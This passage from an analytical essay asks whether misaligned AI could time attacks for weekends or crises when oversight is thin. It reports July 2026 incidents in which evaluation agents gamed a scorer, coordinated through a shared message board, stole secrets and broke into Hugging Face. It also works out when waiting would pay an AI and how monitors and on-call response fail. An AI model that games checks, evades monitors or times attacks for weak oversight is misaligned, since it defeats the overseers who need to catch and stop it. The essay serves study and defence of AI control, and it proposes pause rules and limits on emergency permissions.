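The alert on 19 July came on a Sunday, but any given date has a two in seven chance of falling on a weekend. All three of OpenAI's security alerts in the table came on weekends, which is more striking. Three independent alerts would all fall on weekends about 2 percent of the time, but these were not independent, since they came from the same kind of evaluation on the same systems. Staff who launch multi-day runs during the working week will also often see the results at the weekend. The weekend pattern may therefore reflect human working hours, even though no human planned the attack.

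There is no sign that AISI's agent chose its moment either. Its behaviour began on Saturday 25 July and continued until Tuesday.

It is harder to tell whether the weekend slowed the defenders. OpenAI's on-call staff responded on Saturday 27 June, traced the scanning to the evaluation, and found that agents were using the software store as a message board. They wrongly judged that the run could continue, but they could have made that mistake on a weekday. On 5 July, over a holiday weekend, staff acted the same day. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the message board was, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

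The slow response to the 19 July alert is the best candidate for a weekend effect. The alert came at 5.03 am in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and staff didn't begin stopping the runs until more than five and a half hours later. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine they were running on. AISI took only an hour to respond to its own alert, which came on a Tuesday. But this compares only two cases, and AISI's alert pointed to something more obviously wrong.

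Hugging Face may also have had weaker security cover at the weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), one improvement made after the incident is that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week," which suggests that this was not always the case before.

The weekend doesn't explain the whole delay at AISI, because nobody noticed on Monday either. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some of its models, but it had concentrated on those its staff used for coding, not on research runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These gaps existed every day, so an AI could benefit from them without a crisis or a holiday.

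### Whether it would pay an AI to wait

The July agents were trying to cheat on a test. A more patient AI might wait until a crisis improved its chances. Under the rule given earlier for wars, waiting is worthwhile only if the crisis multiplies the chance of success by more than 1 + M/L, where L is the number of suitable crises a year and M is the rate at which the adversary loses the ability to act. For an AI, M depends on what has to survive until the crisis. The table assumes one suitable crisis every two years and uses illustrative lifetimes.

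| What has to survive | M per year | A crisis must multiply the chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| An army's plan, good for ten years | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| A goal that four out of five successor models inherit | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| One model, replaced after six months on average | 2 | 5 |
| One agent's run, lasting four days on average | 91 | More than 180 |

A single model has far less reason to wait than a state does. A model that lasts six months has only a one in five chance of seeing a crisis, so it should never wait if its chance of success today is above 20 percent. Some models last much less than six months. On 11 June, OpenAI began training the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and by 23 July it had locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is an extreme case, because the attack cut the model's life short.

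One counterargument is that copies of a model can wait easily, because a misaligned model that behaves well looks like a useful product, whereas a terrorist cell has to hide from the police. But extra copies don't lower M if the developer can withdraw all of them together. OpenAI shut down the whole family of models related to the one behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. Copies also spread risk poorly, since one failed attempt can expose the rest.

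A better argument for patience is that a goal might outlast the model. If successors usually inherit the goal, an AI that cares about it rather than its own survival could leave the waiting to them. The July agents showed something similar on a small scale. METR describes an agent that handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget for the same task, and others that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind. This behavior served the narrow aim of cheating the scorer and lasted days or weeks, so it doesn't show that a goal would survive retraining. The table suggests that a lot depends on whether it would.

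A model with a six-month lifetime runs less than a 2 percent risk of being replaced during a three-day wait for the weekend, so even a small advantage on Saturday would justify waiting. If misaligned models ever do time their hostile acts, the pattern is more likely to show up in quiet hours and on weekends than during wars.

As with a cautious state, the rule understates how much a crisis would appeal to an AI that acts only when it is more likely to succeed than fail. But such an AI could also wait for more capable successors.

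An AI waiting for a crisis has to be able to tell when one is happening. It can follow the news if it has internet access, but otherwise it has only its training data and what people tell it. It also has to decide whether to believe reports of a crisis. Developers test models in invented situations, and a tester might well invent a war that has distracted everyone. An AI that suspected this would have to treat the opportunity as less likely to be real.

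### Whether models behave differently when watched

An AI that exploits distracted oversight would have to behave differently depending on who it thinks is watching. Evaluations from 2026 provide some evidence that models can do this, although none involved a crisis.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November, found more signs than before that the model detected when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are evidence of ability, but they do not show that the model behaves worse when it detects no monitoring.

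*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is reassuring, but less so for any model that could tell it was being tested.

AISI ran into the same difficulty when its staff replayed its own incident for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't possible to tell from the attack rates alone whether they have better values or are better at recognising a test.

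The July agents did adapt to a check they believed existed, though OpenAI had not set one up. METR found that they had quickly worked out the answers to their tasks but thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They put enormous effort into evading this scorer, and some altered small parts of their records, when they could have submitted their answers and passed. They paid little attention to human reviewers, and whenever their reasoning mentioned changing the records, the purpose was to fool the scorer.

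Agents can respond strongly to oversight and still be badly wrong about whether it is present. An AI that hopes to exploit a crisis might hold back when nobody is watching, or act because it has read news reports that everyone is busy, even though an automated monitor is still running.

A direct test would give agents the same chance to misbehave in two versions of a task, one mentioning a crisis that has left the overseers short of staff and one describing an ordinary week. No such test appears to have been published. In AISI's exercise, agents went out of bounds in about 8 percent of runs. At that rate, about 250 runs of each version would probably be enough to detect a doubling. The models might realize the scenario is invented, so the testers would also need to count how often the models mentioned being tested.

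### Which parts of oversight a crisis could weaken

Automated monitoring keeps running during holidays, and a staffing shortage alone does not affect it. It can still fail in a crisis if people start using AI in unfamiliar ways and the number of false alarms rises, or if a disaster cuts power to the monitor but not to the system it monitors.

Human review is so limited in normal times that a crisis can't reduce it by much. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours. Even if every record were that short, one person would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used AI for most of the reading.

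AI reviewers have their own weaknesses. METR reports that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents. METR noticed no case of its analysts deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. If a crisis leads a developer to replace human reviewers with AI ones, it should treat the replacements as less independent.

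Distraction could do the most harm when a system needs to be stopped, because someone has to answer the alarm and be willing to interrupt work that may be valuable. In an invented example, automated checks flag 80 percent of harmful attempts, staff look at 90 percent of those flags in time, and they stop the system in 90 percent of the cases they look at. An attempt then succeeds 35 percent of the time. If a crisis lowers the two staff figures to 60 and 70 percent, an attempt succeeds 66 percent of the time, even though the automated checks work as well as before.

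A rule that pauses the system whenever nobody answers a flag in time would remove most of that difference. With the same numbers, an attempt would succeed 27 percent of the time normally and 34 percent during the crisis. The rule would also cause more interruptions from false alarms, which matter more if a hospital or an army depends on the system.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody responds. If the new system meets its targets, staff would pause a run like that of 19 July about an hour after the monitors detected it, rather than five and a half hours after.

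An AI incident can distract staff from overseeing other AI systems. OpenAI put teams from across the company onto the July investigation. It reported all versions of the model family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another that was still in light use. Staff might have missed that version in a calm week too. Still, a developer responding to one misbehaving system needs someone assigned to keep watching the others.

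### Wider and narrower permissions

An emergency can change what an AI system is allowed to do as well as who watches it. A government at war might let AI choose targets or manage power supplies with fewer human approvals, much as FEMA paid out disaster aid with fewer checks. A misaligned system could benefit without evading anyone, because people would be giving it the access.

The July incidents include small examples of crises loosening limits on AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. OpenAI similarly let METR's investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, and METR called this access crucial. Both exceptions had a narrow purpose and met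 a real need. Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting a model before an incident so that nobody has to do it during one.

Governments and companies can also respond by restricting AI. According to Tom's Hardware, American export controls kept Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026. After the attack, OpenAI cut its research systems' internet access and stopped running ExploitGym.

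Whether a crisis leads people to use AI more or to restrict it probably depends on what they blame for it. A war or an epidemic creates work for AI, while an accident caused by AI creates pressure to restrict it. If Anyone Builds It doubts that even an AI disaster would reliably lead to restraint. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that they had to hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. The page points out that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. But it also acknowledges that politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could use a minor disaster to get one. These are arguments from analogy, and the response to the events of July 2026 fits the restrictive pattern better so far.

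For an AI considering whether to wait, a crisis that leads to restrictions may end its chances, so it belongs in M, not L. Suppose half of all crises lead to restrictions. For the model with a six-month lifetime, L falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and M rises from 2 to 2.25. A favourable crisis would then have to multiply the model's chance of success by 10 instead of 5.

Developers and governments can make it harder for a misaligned AI to count on distracted oversight by deciding in advance which permissions they may widen in an emergency, giving each widened permission an expiry date and keeping the automatic pause switched on. The most dangerous change would be to let an AI system approve its own requests because the person who normally approves them is busy.

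### Attention after July

The July incidents drew a lot of attention to AI oversight, as crises often draw attention to the danger that caused them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack "an unprecedented incident". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations of such cases, with deep access for the investigators.

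Some later changes affected which models the public could use. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is not certain that the attack caused the delay, but OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

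Outside evaluators also gained a place inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR and three other organisations that would work within agreed limits. These assessors are employed elsewhere, so a developer can't easily reassign them during a crisis of its own. In that respect they somewhat resemble the separate watch team recommended earlier for governments, although they assess models and safeguards rather than answer alarms at night.

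California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim yet. The prospect of damages gives developers a reason to keep paying for oversight after public interest fades, when alertness alone tends not to be enough.

Reporting deadlines are getting shorter too. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A report filed at either deadline could still come too late to stop an attack, since the July agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Quick reports could still warn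 other developers to look for the same behaviour. But staff have to recognise an incident before they can report it, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.
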